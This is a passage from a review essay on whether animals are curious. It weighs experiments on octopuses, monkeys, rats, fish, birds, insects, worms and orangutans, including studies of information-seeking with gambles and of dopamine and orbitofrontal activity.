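The octopuses' first approach is weaker evidence of curiosity than their later behaviour, because an octopus may go up to anything that falls into its tank in case it is edible, and learn only by touch that it isn't. After touching the shellfish, the octopuses either ate it or ignored it, but they kept paying attention to the toys. In a related study, most octopuses passed the toys from arm to arm or towed them across the surface of the water. By then they seem to have been playing, and an octopus might enjoy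 towing a toy without learning anything.

The rhesus monkeys Harlow described in 1950 seem to have wanted something more specific than the feel of an object. Their puzzle had six catches, clasps and levers that had to come undone in the right order, and the monkeys could see from the start that there was no food inside. They worked at it eagerly until they could open it with high accuracy. According to Harlow, their learning curve looked just like that of animals working for food or water.

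If the monkeys had enjoyed only the handling, they would have enjoyed wrong moves as much as right ones, and it is hard to see why they would have improved so much. Opening the last flap was presumably rewarding, but Harlow's result doesn't show whether the monkeys wanted to find out how the puzzle worked or just liked making the flap open. Researchers could test this by leaving the puzzle with a monkey that had mastered it. If the monkey had wanted to find out how it worked, it should lose interest, but if it liked opening flaps, it might carry on for a long time.

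Monkeys will also work just to look at things they can't handle. *Stimulation Drives*, an encyclopedia article on such experiments, distinguishes the rewards of exploring, looking, handling and hearing. In Butler's 1953 experiment on looking, rhesus monkeys learned to tell colours apart when the only reward was a view out of a window, so neither food nor the pleasure of handling things can explain their learning.

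Kidd and Hayden's worry that the monkey may expect the view to be useful still applies. The monkey may also simply enjoy watching other animals or people, just as people like a window seat even on a train line they know well. If Butler's monkeys wanted information, they should have worked less for a view they had already studied than for a new one of the same kind.

### Danger and boredom

Eating and mating leave an animal exposed, so it makes sense to look around first. Dashiell's hungry rats might have been doing this. It would also explain why the sexually vigorous rats that Nissen watched usually explored an unfamiliar place before trying to mate, sometimes for ten minutes or more.

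Worry about predators doesn't explain the electrified grid so well, because a worried rat could have stayed on its own side and avoided both the shock and the maze. Perhaps the rat was looking for a way out, since the starting box was strange to it too and the maze looked more like a way out than the small closed box did. Nissen could have tested this by letting the rats start from their own cages. The octopuses are better evidence, because they went on handling a plastic cube that had done nothing after several touches and was presumably safe.

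An animal that checks for danger is gathering information. *Curiosity in zebrafish (Danio rerio)?* (Franks, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) mentions that some prey animals approach predators to inspect them despite the risk. If such an animal wants the information only for safety, it isn't curious in the strict sense. But it can notice that something needs investigating, investigate it, and stop when it has found out, and these are most of the abilities that simple curiosity would require.

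Boredom is harder to rule out because most of these animals lived in cages or tanks with little to do. A monkey with nothing to look at might work for any view. If boredom were the whole explanation, the animals with the dullest lives should explore the most, and Franks and colleagues cite evidence for and against this. Mink in bare cages were more drawn to new things than mink in more interesting ones. But rats that lived with other rats in complex cages explored more than rats that lived alone in bare ones, even when it meant giving up a known reward or risking something unpleasant. Isolation may have made the isolated rats fearful as well as bored, so boredom could still have some effect, but it can't be why the rats with more interesting lives explored more.

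### Zebrafish and other fish

Franks and colleagues tried to tell boredom from curiosity by the pattern of an animal's interest. They reasoned that a bored animal should take a brief interest in anything new, while a curious one should stay interested for longer, and in some objects more than others. They kept sixty zebrafish in groups of ten, in large tanks with gravel, rocks and artificial plants. Over a month they hung 30 different objects in each tank, one at a time, for ten minutes each. To measure interest, they counted the fish within two body lengths of the object and subtracted the number in the same place about an hour earlier, when no object was there.

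With the first ten objects, an average of 0.77 extra fish were near the object in the first 100 seconds, and 0.36 in the last 100. With the last ten objects, these numbers fell to 0.06 and 0.16, which Franks and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The order of the objects differed between tanks, so the later objects can't just have been duller. Early on, some objects consistently attracted more interest than others across tanks. Differences between objects accounted for 11% of the variation in interest, and differences between tanks accounted for another 21%.

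The researchers conclude that the fish were seeking information at first, but that by the end their behaviour looked more like a search for stimulation. They suggest that the fish had been learning what to expect from the procedure. After seeing twenty objects that just hung there, the fish could learn little from a twenty-first.

That is plausible, but the effect is small, at less than one extra fish out of ten. Zebrafish also swim in groups, so a few interested fish could have brought others with them. The fish may also have been looking for food. They ate flakes twice a day, and the objects hung just below the surface, where flakes normally appeared. If the fish came up expecting food and gradually learned that none was coming, they would have lost interest in much the same way. Varying their hunger, as Kuba and colleagues did with octopuses, would help settle this. Food explains the differences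 between objects less well, unless the popular ones happened to look or smell edible. Two of the most popular were a small white shell and a large neon pink ball.

General arousal explains part of the fish's behavior. For the first 100 seconds after an object went into the tank, the fish fought less, swam closer together and kept away from the bottom. Then they went back to normal. This effect was as strong at the end of the month as at the beginning, so it looks like a reaction to something entering the tank. Interest in the objects themselves faded over the month and depended on the object, so the same arousal can't explain it.

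Fear seems an unlikely explanation too. Zebrafish tend to dive when stressed, and these fish dived less than usual. Objects that people rated as looking like predators attracted no more interest than the rest. That comparison is weak evidence, though, because ratings of how complex or unnatural the objects were didn't predict interest either. The fish may have been responding to a smell, or to the way water moved around the object.

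Experiments on other fish have given mixed results. *Spontaneous object recognition*, a 2015 review, describes four-day-old guppies that spent less time near a new object than near one they had met half an hour before. Fear of the new object could have outweighed any curiosity they had. In one experiment, zebrafish preferred a new shape on a video screen for at least three hours after seeing the old one, while another experiment found no clear preference for new objects.

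A test that measured fear and interest separately would be more useful. In *Differential captivity and experiential conditions and its impact on the behaviour and cognition of Picasso triggerfish* (2026), researchers waited until a fish was in its refuge, then put a new object, such as a yellow ball or a stack of Lego bricks, at the other end of the tank. For ten minutes they recorded how long the fish hid and how often it bit the object. Fish tested individually also can't follow one another. But a fish may bite a strange object to investigate it or to eat it, so experimenters would need to vary hunger here too.

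### What exploring is good for

Even if exploring has its own motive, an animal might be seeking stimulation and learn things only as a side effect. Evidence that animals learn a lot by exploring helps to explain why the motive would have evolved, but it doesn't show whether they explore in order to learn.

A rat that has learned a route to food knows a series of turns from one starting point, and a single obstacle can make that knowledge useless. Exploring gives it something more like a map, which lets it start from anywhere, get around obstacles, and reach places by paths it has never taken.

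In another experiment that Nagel describes, Renner (1988) studied the later benefits of exploring objects. Some of his rats grew up with wooden toys, sections of tunnel and metal enclosures, while others had only bedding, food and water. In the test, a noisy remote-controlled car chased each rat around an arena. The escape route was under a box that the rat could enter only from the top. All the rats explored the arena on their first visit, but only those that had grown up with the objects escaped within three minutes.

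The two groups probably differed in more than what they had learned. Rats that spend their youth climbing over things are likely to be stronger, and Nagel says exploring gave the rats courage as well as skill. A bold, athletic rat might find its way into the box without knowing any more about boxes. A better comparison group would be rats that had as much exercise but nothing new to explore.

Still, a rat investigating a wooden toy could not have foreseen the car. Rats that explored only when they expected a benefit would have been unprepared for it. An animal does better if it finds exploring worthwhile at the time, whatever use it later makes of the information.

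This supports the view that the function of exploring is learning, which even *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* accepts. But a rat can explore without wanting to learn, just as a thirsty dog can drink without wanting the right fluid balance. The rat might just like new places. As long as it usually learns something there, exploring can evolve without the rat caring about learning as such.

Fading interest also doesn't show whether animals explore in order to learn. Nissen's rats crossed the grid 48 times in the first five minutes, then 29, 23 and 20 times in the next three periods. This was probably because the maze had become less interesting rather than because the shocks discouraged them, since rats at their hungriest kept crossing at a fairly steady rate. But we would expect interest to fade whether the rats wanted to learn about the maze or only liked it while it was new.

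A better test would offer an animal two equally new things, one with a pattern it could learn and one that changed at random. An animal that only liked novelty would have no reason to prefer the first, but one that wanted to learn would. Experimenters can also test this without new places or objects, by seeing whether a monkey will give up some of its juice to find out sooner how a gamble has turned out.

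## Do animals value information they cannot use?

Monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings will all sometimes give up part of a reward to learn the result of a gamble sooner, even though they can't use the information. A monkey, for example, may give up some of its juice to find out a few seconds early. Curious animals should do this if curiosity makes information itself seem worth having. It is less clear whether they want to know the result or just like learning that they have won.

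### How the test works

The test goes back to an experiment that the psychologist Wyckoff ran on pigeons around 1950 (described in *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*, Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022). Each pigeon had a white key to peck. In some periods pecking produced food every 30 seconds, in others it never did, and the two alternated unpredictably. If the pigeon stepped on a pedal, the key turned red in a good period and green in a bad one. The pedal had no effect on the food, but the pigeons readily learned to press it.

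Wyckoff's pigeons may have had a use for the information, since a bird that knows pecking won't be rewarded can rest. Later experimenters therefore gave the animal nothing to do after its choice. It picks one of two options, waits perhaps ten seconds, and then either gets a reward or doesn't. A signal appears straight after the choice, and it shows whether the reward is coming if the animal picked the informative option but is meaningless if it picked the other. The experimenter can then make the informative option give less reward, to test how much reward the animal will give up for the information.

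How much there is to find out depends on how uncertain the outcome is, which one can measure in bits. If the chance of winning is p, the uncertainty is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For a 50–50 gamble, each term of the formula is 0.5, so learning the result provides 1 bit of information. For a 90–10 gamble, the terms are about 0.14 and 0.33, for a total of 0.47 bits. When the outcome is certain, H is zero. The measure that Kang and colleagues used for trivia questions, P(1 − P), has a similar shape.

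Wang and Hayden (2019), in *Monkeys are curious about counterfactual outcomes*, use three criteria for calling an animal curious. The animal must give up some reward for the information, the information must have no immediate practical benefit, and the amount of reward the animal gives up must depend systematically on how much information there is. The last criterion is useful because an animal might simply enjoy bright signals, in which case it would give up as much reward to see the result of a near-certainty as to see the result of a toss-up.

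### Monkeys that find out early

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, let two rhesus monkeys choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. One colour brought up a symbol whose shape revealed whether the monkey would get a big or a small drink of water, while the other brought up a symbol whose shape was random. The drink came a few seconds after the choice, and the two sizes were equally likely whichever colour the monkey had chosen. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other chose it nearly always.

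The information didn't get the monkeys any extra water, but it might have helped them enjoy the water more. A monkey that knows a big drink is coming could tense its cheeks to swish the water around its mouth. To control for this, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka added a second symbol that always revealed the size of the drink well before it arrived. Whichever colour the monkeys chose, they now had time to prepare, and the only difference was whether they found out at once or slightly later. They still preferred to find out at once. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys changed their choices, so they weren't just choosing a colour they liked.

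The monkeys did not have to give up anything for this information. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, then let monkeys choose between gambles with different amounts of water at stake. The monkeys reliably gave up water to see the result in advance. According to the University of Rochester, they would take the informative gamble even when it offered up to 25% less water than the one that made them wait for the result. Hayden was surprised by how much water they would give up, and remarked that they never got bored of the task.

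This meets the first two of Wang and Hayden's criteria, and there is also evidence for the third. In their review of these experiments, *To know or not to know?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) report that monkeys and people both want advance information more when the outcome is more uncertain.

### The pull of good news

A dog that often hears a clicker just before it gets a treat comes to like the sound of the clicker. In the same way, a symbol that regularly comes before a big drink may become attractive in itself. The informative option produces this symbol half the time and a disappointing one the other half. If the good symbol attracts the monkey more than the bad one puts it off, the monkey will prefer the informative option even if it doesn't care about knowing which drink is coming. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their experiment can't rule this out.

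The effect of uncertainty doesn't rule out the possibility that an animal only likes good news. Suppose the chance of winning is p. Good news then comes with probability p and raises the animal's expectation of winning from p to 1, an improvement of 1 − p. If the animal enjoys good news in proportion to the improvement and ignores bad news, its average enjoyment is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a 50–50 gamble and 0.09 for a 90–10 gamble. Such an animal could therefore also give up the most to learn the result of a 50–50 gamble, and would meet all three criteria.

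Pigeons are the best evidence for the good-news explanation. They will give up a lot of food for informative signals, and *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* cites a 2009 study of pigeons by Gipson and colleagues as a case that a theory of curiosity should cover. In later experiments, pigeons and starlings chose the informative option even when it gave 80% less food, a much larger loss than the monkeys accepted. Rats will give up at least 20% of their food for information, but they lose interest when the loss gets very large. If the amount of food an animal gives up measured its curiosity, pigeons would be far more curious than rats.

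But pigeons don't seem to want bad news. In several experiments, researchers removed the signal for food and left only the signal for no food. This resolved the uncertainty just as well, since the signal's absence meant that food was coming, but the pigeons didn't keep working for the signal. The evidence is also mixed on whether pigeons' preference for information grows as the outcome becomes more uncertain. González and colleagues found that it does, while Roper and Zentall found no such effect.

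Ajuwon and colleagues gave 24 rats a choice between two levers, each with a 50% chance of delivering four sugar pellets ten seconds later. For eight of the rats, pressing the informative lever played one sound if food was coming and another if it wasn't. The researchers removed one of these sounds for the other rats, so that eight heard only the no-food sound and eight heard only the food sound, with silence before the other outcome. Over the final three sessions, the rats chose the informative lever 99.8% of the time with both sounds, 90% with only the no-food sound and 98.8% with only the food sound.

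The 90% may show that rats want to know what is coming, or that these rats were drawn to silence as a signal of food. The only sound they ever got from the informative lever meant that there would be no food, and they had evidently learned that silence meant food. In the ten seconds before an outcome, they spent an average of 1.76 seconds with their heads in the food tray after silence from the lever, and 0.70 seconds after the sound. Silence would be a less noticeable signal than a sound, which would explain why this group took longer to develop its preference. Ajuwon and colleagues don't think their results clearly favour either explanation, and suggest that both motives may contribute.

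The good-news explanation has trouble explaining why animals would give up a lot of food for a signal, though. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* points out that the signal would have to be considerably more rewarding than food itself. That would be odd, since a sound or a coloured light is attractive only because it goes with food.

Another difficulty is that goldfish learned what the signals in such an experiment meant but showed no preference for the informative option. The researchers argue that if ordinary conditioning were enough to produce the preference, goldfish should have it too, and that species with the preference may have evolved an additional mechanism for reducing uncertainty. This is suggestive, but the good-news explanation also requires good signals to have more effect than bad ones, which may not be true in goldfish.

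### Hunting for food that isn't coming

*Irrational choice and the value of information*, a study of starlings by Vasconcelos and colleagues, may explain, without invoking curiosity, why the birds give up so much food for information they cannot use. A wild bird that discovers it won't catch the insect it is chasing can stop and look for another. The researchers suggest that when starlings judge how good an option is, they leave out any time spent waiting after bad news, because in the wild they wouldn't have waited.

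As a made-up example, suppose each wait lasts ten seconds, and the informative option gives food 10% of the time while the other option gives it 50% of the time. In 100 choices, the informative option produces 10 meals. If the bird counts only the waits that followed good news, those waits total 100 seconds, or one meal every 10 seconds. The other option produces 50 meals in 1,000 seconds, or one every 20 seconds. The informative option therefore seems twice as good to the bird, although it gives only a fifth as much food.

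On this explanation, the starling is trying to get food with a method of counting that works badly in the laboratory. It values only the food, so it isn't curious in the strict sense.

The explanation depends on when the bird finds out. If the signal comes so late that uncertainty lasts equally long for both options, there is no time to leave out, and the preference should disappear. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested one group of starlings with signals timed this way. Starlings value early information more than late information, as the theory predicts. But this doesn't show that the theory is right, because monkeys also prefer early information, and so would any animal that found uncertainty unpleasant.

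### Information that isn't a signal for anything

In nearly all these experiments, the information concerns a reward the animal is about to get. Wang and Hayden note that the animal's choices may therefore be a by-product of the way rewards reinforce behaviour. So they offered rhesus monkeys information about what would have happened if the monkeys had chosen the other gamble. Nagel reports that the monkeys gave up juice for useless information, and gave up more when the odds were closer to 50–50.

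This is much better evidence of wanting to know. Learning what the other gamble would have paid doesn't tell the monkey that a drink is coming, so it isn't good news in that sense. The monkey might be pleased to learn that the other gamble would have been worse, but presumably it is disappointed just as often. It might also want the information because it hopes to choose better next time. The information doesn't help with that in the laboratory, but the monkey may not realise this, as with Butler's monkeys and their window.

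The result may not be reliable. In her master's thesis, *For the Sake of Curiosity*, Haseltine (2023) also tested whether monkeys would choose to see what they had missed. Her subjects included humans and rhesus macaques, the species that Wang and Hayden used, but only the humans' choices differed from chance. The monkeys may not have understood what the information was about, which is a risk in any experiment on outcomes that did not occur. Even so, the best evidence that monkeys want more than good news comes from one design in one laboratory, and it should be tested with other designs and in other laboratories.

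Young children do seem to want this sort of information. FitzGibbon, Moll and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual curiosity in preschool children*, found that four- and five-year-olds spontaneously checked what they would have got from options they hadn't taken. They did so more often after a bad outcome than after a good one, and mostly checked alternatives that had been within their control. Someone looking for good news would have little reason to check after a bad outcome, when the alternative is more likely to have been better and seeing it is likely to bring regret. Perhaps the children were trying to learn from their mistakes, in which case they would have seen the information as useful.

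Adults also seek information that is neither useful nor a signal of a reward. In Hsee and Ruan's experiment, for example, people preferred clicking trick pens that might shock them. Nagel points out that anyone who only wanted variety could have alternated between the safe pens and the ones that always gave a shock. Instead, people on average clicked more of the uncertain pens than of the other two kinds combined. The numbers varied a lot from person to person, with a standard deviation of 3.67 clicks for the uncertain pens.

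The good-news explanation doesn't fit the pens very well. The best possible outcome of clicking an uncertain pen was no shock, which the safe pens already guaranteed. Someone might still enjoy the relief of avoiding a shock, as some gamblers enjoy avoiding a loss. Lau and colleagues (2020), whose work Nagel also describes, showed people videos of magic tricks and offered them a chance to learn how the trick worked at some risk of an electric shock. People accepted a greater risk when they were more curious. This is harder to explain as a desire for good news, because learning how a trick works doesn't indicate that anything else good is coming.

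Experimenters could offer animals a wider range of information they cannot use. Ajuwon and colleagues suggest testing whether animals want to find out about other individuals, the layout of their habitat, or the type of food coming rather than the amount. They mention one experiment without food, in which rats sought information about upcoming shocks. But a signal that no shock is coming might be welcome in itself, and a rat that knows a shock is coming can brace for it. The review concludes that the most convincing evidence of human-like curiosity comes mainly from rhesus macaques, which seems right, though Haseltine's result makes this conclusion less secure.

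### What happens in the brain

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in bursts when something is better than an animal expected, and briefly go quiet when it is worse. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded 47 presumed dopamine neurons while the monkeys made their choices. The neurons typically became more active when a symbol signaled a big drink and less active when it signaled a small one. They also became more active when the monkey saw the informative target on its own, and less active when it saw the uninformative one, though both led to the same amount of water on average.

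The neurons seemed to reflect how much the monkey wanted the information, not just that it was available. The difference in their responses to the two targets was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference. In the other monkey, it was larger on days when the monkey chose information more often (a correlation of 0.44). The neurons' responses to water showed no significant relationship of this kind. The link to preference matters because some dopamine neurons also respond to unpleasant or merely alerting events (Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka, 2010, *Dopamine in motivational control*), so a burst of activity alone would be weak evidence that an animal valued something.

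The recordings show that the monkeys valued the offer of information, but not why. Their dopamine neurons should respond to the informative target in the same way whether the monkeys value the information itself or like the target because it often leads to good news. Brain scans give some support to the idea that people want advance information so that they can savour a coming reward. In *The value of what's to come*, Iigaya and colleagues found that as people waited, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, tracked the pleasure of anticipation that their model predicted. When advance information arrived, dopamine regions of the midbrain responded to changes in how much reward and enjoyable anticipation people could expect. People's interest in the result of a gamble may therefore come partly from liking good news.

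Blanchard and colleagues studied the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that helps to evaluate options. The monkeys combined the value of the water and the value of the information when they chose, but neurons in this region represented the two values independently. A neuron's response to the amount of water didn't predict its response to the information, so these neurons apparently don't treat information as a little extra water. That fits the idea that information has a value of its own, but the brain might also keep a separate record of how attractive a good-news signal is.

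Researchers have since begun to study the same question in mice, whose brain circuits they can examine and manipulate in more detail. Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023), in *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*, trained mice on a similar task that used odours as signals. The mice chose to find out about an uncertain reward even though knowing couldn't change it, and Bussell and colleagues report that the mice gave up water to do so. As in monkeys, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex represented the value of the information. Mice therefore have much the same preference as monkeys, though in both species it may be a preference for good news rather than for information.

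Another mouse experiment avoids that doubt because it involves no signals for reward. In 2021, Ahmadlou and colleagues used light to activate a circuit that runs from the cortex to deeper parts of the brain. According to the review by Ajuwon and colleagues, this could make mice prefer interacting with new objects to food, and it also made them investigate other mice more. Activating the circuit shows that it can *cause* an animal to investigate, whereas recording from neurons shows only that their activity accompanies curiosity. But the mice may have been attracted to novelty without wanting to learn anything, as with the rats that explored mazes. Nobody has yet activated such a circuit and checked whether the animal will then give up more to learn the result of a gamble it didn't take.

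### Does shared circuitry mean shared feeling?

Lau and colleagues scanned people who were hungry for a snack or curious about a trick, and found that both states involved the same reward areas in the striatum. These areas were also active when people decided whether to risk a shock for the snack or the answer. Together with the findings on monkeys' dopamine neurons, this suggests that the brain values information using some of the same machinery it uses for food and water, and that curiosity is more than an intellectual judgement that leads to action. On the functional reading of "affective", this is good evidence that curiosity is an affective state.

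Activity in reward circuits is much weaker evidence that a curious monkey feels anything. Scientists often define reward by what it does. *Seeking motivation and reward*, for example, defines a reward as anything that prompts and reinforces approach, and deliberately leaves out conscious experience. A reward circuit in this sense makes animals approach things and learn to approach them again. People usually enjoy it when that happens and can say so, but a monkey can't report whether it does.

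If monkeys feel thirst, and these circuits have something to do with the feeling, then the shared circuitry is some reason to think that monkeys feel curiosity too. Someone who doubts that monkeys feel thirst can't infer any feeling from the same neurons' response to information. Even if both assumptions are right, the conclusion calls for caution, because hunger and curiosity feel different to people despite the overlap in the striatum. Whatever makes them feel different must be somewhere else, and monkeys may lack it.

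Researchers who study animal memory have faced a similar problem. People remember past events partly by reliving them, and nobody knew how to test whether a bird does that. Clayton and Dickinson instead tested whether scrub jays could remember what food they had hidden, where, and when. The jays could, and the researchers called this "episodic-like" memory because they hadn't shown that the birds relive anything. Ajuwon and colleagues recommend the same approach to curiosity, which would mean agreeing on what curious animals do and leaving open what curiosity is like for them. Rhesus monkeys that give up some of their reward for information they cannot use already show much of this behaviour.

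## Does curiosity depend on how intelligent a creature is?

The best evidence that animals want information for its own sake comes from rhesus monkeys, which are more intelligent than most animals. The evidence may come from monkeys only because researchers find them easy to train on gambles. But curiosity could depend on intelligence in several ways. It might require some cognition, such as memory and expectations. Intelligence might widen the range of things a creature can be curious about. Or intelligence might create the motive, so that any sufficiently intelligent creature would start wanting to find things out.

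Evidence that curiosity needs some cognition, or that intelligence widens it, does not show that intelligence creates the motive. A chimpanzee that fiddles with a padlock may have no stronger wish to find things out than a tortoise that walks past it. The chimpanzee has hands and can think of more things to try, which could explain the difference in behavior.

### Comparing species in the zoo

In 1966, Stephen Glickman and Richard Sroges published a survey of more than 100 species of zoo animals. As Nagel describes it, they put wooden blocks, steel chains, wooden dowels, rubber tubing and crumpled paper into the cages for six minutes at a time, in sizes that roughly suited each animal. They scored how much the animals looked at and handled the objects. Primates responded most, with carnivores close behind, and reptiles responded least, except for an Orinoco crocodile that attacked every object.

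This is roughly the order we would expect if cleverer animals were more curious, but Nagel suspects that the objects, which people chose, suited the way primates grasp and carnivores chase better than anything a snake or an armadillo does. Anteaters scored well for their group because their tongues fitted into the tubing. Six minutes is also short for an animal that moves as little as a snake. Keepers have since seen crocodilians play often enough to think it normal, so the Orinoco crocodile may not have been so unusual.

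Animals of the same species also differed a lot. One hedgehog only bristled, while another chewed the blocks and tubes and carried them around. A porcupine ignored everything in its first test, then grasped and chewed everything in its second while dancing on its hind legs. Improbable Research's *How curious is the kangaroo (and other animals)* (2015) quotes the results for five kangaroos, none of which scored above 6 for any object except the paper. The oldest male started eating the paper, which looks more like appetite than curiosity, and the experimenters stopped the test after two minutes of steady chewing. The youngest became so upset that the experimenters couldn't finish its test. With so few animals of each kind, a species' place in the ranking could depend on which ones the zoo had.

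A later zoo study, *Curious creatures*, tested six species with new objects. The Barbary sheep and the red-tailed black cockatoos didn't touch the objects. Parrots have a reputation for cleverness, so either the cockatoos were clever but incurious or these objects didn't interest them. We can't distinguish between these explanations by counting only contact with objects.

The evidence of a trend is better within primates, which all have hands of some kind. *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects* (Laumer, Kansal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the inclination to explore objects by handling them increases from lemurs and their relatives to the monkeys of the Americas, then the monkeys of Africa and Asia, and then the great apes. Great apes also do more complicated things with objects, such as combining two of them, and humans do more complicated things still.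 So among primates, exploring seems to increase with intelligence. But this doesn't show that more intelligent primates like finding things out more, because an ape that can think of twenty things to do with a stick will take longer to run out of them than a lemur that can think of three, even if both like finding things out equally.

### How simple can a curious creature be?

If even one simple creature is curious, curiosity doesn't require high intelligence, so the simplest candidates are more informative than the ranking. Honeybees are among the best candidates. Before a young bee starts foraging, it flies around the hive and learns a rough map of the landscape. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* uses these flights as an example of how widespread the search for information is. The flights have an object, the area around the hive, and the bee isn't looking for food at the time.

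The flights might still be a fixed routine that a bee performs at a certain age, as a caterpillar spins a cocoon. But experienced bees make similar flights again after a beekeeper moves the hive, which suggests that unfamiliar surroundings set them off. We would also want to know whether the bee values what it learns. Bees can weigh one thing against another, since they will put up with more heat for stronger sugar. To test for curiosity in the same way, experimenters could see whether a young bee would put up with heat, or pass over sugar, to look at unfamiliar ground. (A lost bee that circles until it spots the hive is a worse example. It wants to get home.)

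Bumblebees can learn to solve a problem by watching other bees solve it. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* argues that anyone who thinks curiosity is a desire to know must suppose that such a bee wants to know *how that thing opens*, which seems too sophisticated for a bee. But it isn't clear that the bee is curious. It may stay near successful bees because they tend to be near food, and learn from them without wanting to. The case for curiosity would be stronger if bumblebees watched unfamiliar behavior for longer than familiar behavior when there was no food around. Honeybees that follow a returning forager's dance to learn where to fly may not be curious either, since what they learn leads them to food.

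Fruit flies in a Y-shaped maze tend to visit the arm they haven't been in recently, a behaviour called alternation. Lewis and colleagues (2017) tested flies in small mazes of this kind, and Nagel cites their work as showing what some researchers consider a rudimentary form of curiosity. *Modelling TDP-43 proteinopathy in Drosophila uncovers shared and neuron-specific targets*, a study of flies with a model of human brain disease, instead uses alternation to test working memory. The researchers filmed each fly for ten one-minute trials and counted how often three visits in a row took it to three different arms.

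A fly that chose at random whenever it left an arm of the maze would alternate half the time, because one of the other two arms is always the one it was in before. To do better, it only needs to remember where it has just been and avoid going back. As with rats, alternation alone isn't good evidence of curiosity, but for rats there is other evidence.

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the simplest candidate for curiosity. When it loses its food, it first searches a small area and then starts to range widely. Calhoun, Chalasani and Sharpee showed in 2014 that a searcher would do much the same if it always moved to learn as much as possible about where the food was. But the worm seems to be after food, and natural selection could have shaped its movements to fit this rule without making information attractive to it.

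The accounts of curiosity from earlier sections apply to the four cases as follows. The knowledge view here is Nagel's version, because it requires the least of the animal.

| Behaviour | Ross's description | Curiosity as a desire for knowledge | Motoric theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybees' flights around the hive | Yes, if the surroundings matter to the bee and not just the flying | Yes, if surprises on the flight reward the bee | Yes, if unfamiliarity triggers the flights and learning rewards them |
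| Bumblebees watching other bees | Unclear, because food may be all they want | Unclear, for the same reason | Unclear, though the theory allows it |
| Fruit flies alternating in a maze | Probably not, since no particular place seems to interest them | Not without evidence that surprise rewards them | Not without evidence that learning rewards them |
| Roundworms searching for food | No, since food and not information ends the search | No, since information is only a means to food | No, since nothing suggests that learning rewards them |

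The accounts disagree about what a curious creature has in mind, but in each row their verdicts depend mostly on the same thing, whether the creature values finding out apart from any food it brings. İnan's stricter version of the knowledge view would exclude all four creatures, because it requires awareness of one's own ignorance.

Every account of curiosity requires some cognition, since a creature must at least tell the familiar from the unfamiliar and remember what it has found. A honeybee can do both. If curiosity turns out to motivate its flights, then a brain the size of a grass seed is enough for curiosity. But *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* notes that there is no evidence that the mechanisms behind such behaviour in insects resemble those in mammals. Rats and monkeys are therefore safer examples of curiosity in animals far less intelligent than adult humans.

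### Wild orangutans and zoo orangutans

Comparing animals of the same species removes most of the differences in bodies and brains. Wild and captive orangutans, for example, react very differently to new things. Forss, Schuppli and colleagues (2015), in *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans*, left new objects on platforms in the forest canopy and filmed what happened. Over several months, the wild orangutans gradually came closer as the objects became familiar, but avoided touching them. Orangutans in two zoos approached new objects at once.

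Zoo and wild orangutans also differ in daily life. Laumer and colleagues recorded about 12,000 occasions on which 51 Sumatran orangutans explored an object by handling it. Those in zoos did this more often than those in the wild, and they used 123 kinds of exploratory action, compared with 63 in the wild. Thirteen of the actions in zoos involved tools, compared with three in the wild. Zoo orangutans also did more with natural objects that both groups had, so better toys in zoos don't fully explain the difference.

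Zoo orangutans have regular meals, no predators and, because they spend more time on the ground, two free hands, but nothing suggests that they are born more intelligent than wild ones. Exploration also changes with age in a way that intelligence can't easily explain. Max Planck Society's *Zoo life boosts curiosity* (2025) reports that wild orangutans explore much less after weaning, at about eight years old, while those in zoos keep exploring as adults. At that age, a wild orangutan has to start finding its own food, but it presumably isn't becoming less intelligent.

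Wild orangutans do show curiosity. In *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans' curiosity*, Schuppli, Nellissen and colleagues (2023) hung a honey-filled log near 23 wild orangutans in 170 trials. The orangutans looked at the log in 68% of the trials and approached it in 64%, but touched it in only 8%. In about 40% of the trials where they touched it, they used a tool, which kept their hands at a safe distance.

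The log had honey inside and honeycomb on the outside, so some of this interest was probably hunger. But the results show that an experimenter who only counts touches can miss a cautious animal's interest. Young orangutans looked at the log for an average of 233 seconds, mothers for 103, and adult males without the large cheek pads of dominant males for 34. The young ones were also more likely than these males to scratch or make calls that suggest agitation, so they seem to have been both more interested and more nervous.

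The orangutans looked for longer and went closer when a companion was also approaching the log. This fits *The reluctant innovator* (2016), which reports that young orangutans avoid exploring on their own and gain nearly all their learned skills through exploration that others prompt. Forss and colleagues suggest that zoo keepers act as additional role models, showing the apes that new things are safe. *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* (Forss, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar effect in a study with eight new stimuli and seven groups of monkeys.

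### Are the curious ones better at solving problems?

In *Curiosity boosts orang-utan problem-solving ability* (2017), Damerius, Graber and colleagues measured how 61 captive orangutans responded to new things in five tasks, then tested their physical reasoning, self-control and tool use. Only curiosity predicted how well they did on these tests. Orangutans that people had cared for, or that lived with other orangutans, tended to be more curious. The researchers call this curiosity "an artefact of captivity", a potential that orangutans express only in special conditions.

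That description seems right for the readiness to approach a strange object and pull it apart, but too strong for curiosity as an affective state, given how long wild orangutans will look at a log. Captivity may remove what inhibits curiosity more than it creates curiosity.

Damerius, Forss and colleagues (2017) examined the link with problem-solving in more detail in a larger study, *Orientation toward humans predicts cognitive performance in orang-utans*. They gave 103 captive orangutans a box of honey with four problems of increasing difficulty, from removing a stick to pushing a rope into a curved channel. The typical orangutan solved only one, and eleven solved none. The variety of an orangutan's exploration accounted for 27% of the differences in performance, while the time it spent exploring accounted for 9%. Exploring the relevant parts of the box accounted for 36%, and exploring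 the irrelevant parts for 3%.

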